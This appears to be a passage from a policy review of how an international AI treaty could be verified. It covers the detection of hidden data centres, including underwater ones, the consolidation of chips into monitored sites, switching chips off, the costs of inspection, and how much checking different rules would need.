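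Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden data centre. A utility can see a constant load of 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. At 0.1 MW, the data centre is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. The utility also has to cooperate, which it probably won't if its own government is hiding the site. Monitoring internet traffic doesn't help much either, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster.

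All of this gets harder if the operator hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from Clymer's analysis alone. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. They also describe deliberate concealment as under-investigated. They don't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is a large omission for a treaty.

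Checks at declared sites also get weaker as thresholds fall, so they might fail before the search does if governments were unwilling to shut down sites they had doubts about. For example, at a site with 10,000 H100s, a power meter can rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations under some conditions where it can't rule out one of 10²⁴.

The usefulness of human sources depends less on the size of the building. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A small hidden site would involve fewer people, and so fewer potential informants.

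### The underwater route

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100s hidden on the seabed. Researchers have worried about this kind of hidden site. Small underwater data centres exist. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, for two years, and the Chinese company Highlander operates them commercially.

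The frontier version would need 150 to 200 MW, spread over 75 to 100 sealed pods. Submarine cables can already deliver that much power, and seawater makes cooling easy. The main obstacle is maintenance. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs involve someone unplugging or cleaning a connector, which is impossible inside a sealed pod. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would be expensive and cause long delays.

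Such a site would be hard to detect once it was running. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most coastal waters, natural temperature changes would mask its heat. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km of the site, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters. They would also pick up much the same hum from ships and wind farms.

Building the site would be much easier to detect. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the necessary power cables, and satellites can track them. This tracking would miss a site finished before the agreement began, although frequent repairs might still reveal it.

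Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a much harder route than an underground site or one that looks like an ordinary industrial building. Underwater sites are therefore a lower priority for the search, but the search on land remains just as hard.

### Gathering chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement deals with all three monitoring tasks by reducing the number of places where AI chips may be kept. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

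The rules for these sites are strict. For example, inspectors might need to be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an international airport. The operator would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

Gathering the chips also simplifies the search. Once the deadline has passed, any larger cluster outside a declared site breaks the agreement, so a verifier that finds one doesn't have to work out whether it was training a model or running a chatbot.

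A more detailed timetable in the draft's appendix starts with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate how long a cluster of each size would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

| Cluster size | Deadline for monitoring | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | 1.2 days for 10,000 |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days for 1,000 |
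| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days for 100 |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years for 16 |

The smallest clusters in each range would come under monitoring at about the time they could complete a prohibited run. This order is sensible, but it depends on finding the clusters. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 H100s to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Domestic authorities would have to use sales records and compulsory reports to find most of the small ones. If the government were hiding them, other countries would depend on informants, intelligence and their own inspections.

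Verification at the declared sites would be continuous. A technical body would choose from methods that include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-execution. Before any training run above 10²² operations, the operator would have to disclose all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

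### Switching chips off

If the technical body found these checks inadequate for some chips, the operator would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors or another approved method would keep checking that they stayed off.

Shutting chips off is a strong fallback because it is much easier to verify that a chip is off than what it is computing. A power meter that can't detect a small amount of hidden training on a busy chip can still easily distinguish a busy chip from one with no power, and this check doesn't require anyone to see the operator's code. Koopmanschap and Barten add that when the chips are in one building, someone can cut power to all of them from a single point.

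Idling the chips is also expensive. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million. Over a four-year service life, each idle day wastes about $200,000, before counting lost business. That would give operators a good reason to cooperate with less drastic checks. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first taking steps such as asking for clarification, carrying out a focused investigation and demanding more intrusive checks for a limited purpose.

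A political weakness of the draft is that the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including decisions to switch off their own chips. If China vetoed an order to switch off chips at a Chinese site, the United States would know that verification had failed, but the chips would keep running.

A government that left the agreement could also turn switched-off chips back on almost immediately, whereas rebuilding a destroyed stock of chips could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues considered destruction but didn't think the extra delay was clearly worth losing all the permitted uses of AI.

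### What the intrusion costs

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information as one risk of their proposal. Inspectors from a rival government would work inside data centres that hold company secrets and sometimes military ones. The draft forbids them from removing data or storage devices, but they would still remember what they saw.

For sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Governments would probably insist on this. But a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do so at the site with the lightest inspections. Scher and colleagues worry that other parties might see the different treatment as unfair.

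Countries other than the United States and China would lose the most sovereignty, because those two would at first be the only members of the governing council. Other participating countries could join its discussions by invitation but could not vote on the limits on their own data centres. Countries that refused to join the agreement could not buy AI chips from those that had.

Scher and colleagues also accept that governments could abuse the powers to monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the current AI race is more dangerous because it could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to people who already think superintelligence may arrive soon.

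Most other proposals are less demanding. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this draft would gather chips into monitored sites. Aguirre's proposal has no on-site inspectors and relies on licences, controls built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. That would protect secrets much better, but the chip security and cryptography aren't ready. In the comparison, his proposal and Al Ramiah and colleagues' also lack a method for finding hidden sites.

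Raising the threshold is another way to reduce the intrusion. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, which 80,000 H100s would take a year to reach, the verifier could concentrate on large data centres, which are also the easiest to find. Based on the estimate in the table above, putting two resident inspectors in every data centre above 10 MW, as American nuclear power plants have, would take 670 to 2,650 inspectors. Covering every data centre above 0.1 MW would take 20,000 to 60,000. Many of these buildings contain no AI chips, and moving the chips into fewer buildings would reduce the number of sites to inspect, but the difference is still large. For comparison, the IAEA has about 280 active inspectors.

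Arms control has a precedent for setting limits according to what verifiers can detect. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But a high threshold permits more powerful models, and nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a low one.

However, a serious drawback of their low threshold is that the agreement would probably burden honest owners of small clusters more than dishonest ones. Honest owners of 20 or 50 chips would have to accept monitoring, while a dishonest owner of 100 would remain difficult to find.

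### Rules that need less

Many rules can be verified without all of this. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can skip some of the work when the claim is narrow, particularly when an operator wants to show that it did something rather than that it didn't do something. The table applies this to several rules, most of them from the proposals above.

| Rule | On-site monitoring | Workload check | Outside search |
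|---|---|---|---|
| Keep exported chips out of a country | Occasional visits to count chips | No | Yes, for diverted chips |
| Limit the computing speed of each site | Chip counts | Only to see which chips work together | Yes |
| Give other countries access to a particular model | Some | Yes, of the declared service | No |
| Give other countries access to the developer's best model | Yes | Yes, of all large-scale use | Yes |
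| Ban training above a compute threshold | Yes | Yes, of all large-scale use | Yes |
| Ban research into better AI algorithms | Yes | Yes, including the content of the work | Yes, but it can't find the smallest clusters |

The wording of the two model-sharing rules changes how much the verifier has to check. If a developer promises access to a particular model, the verifier only has to confirm that the answers come from that model. The verifier also has to establish that the developer isn't keeping a better model at a hidden site if the promise is for access to its best one.

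A ban on algorithm research is the hardest to enforce, since useful experiments may need fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. He therefore prioritizes informants, intelligence and interviews with researchers, and suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted. He also guesses informally that making frontier AI research a crime would itself reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, provided that people believed governments would enforce the ban.
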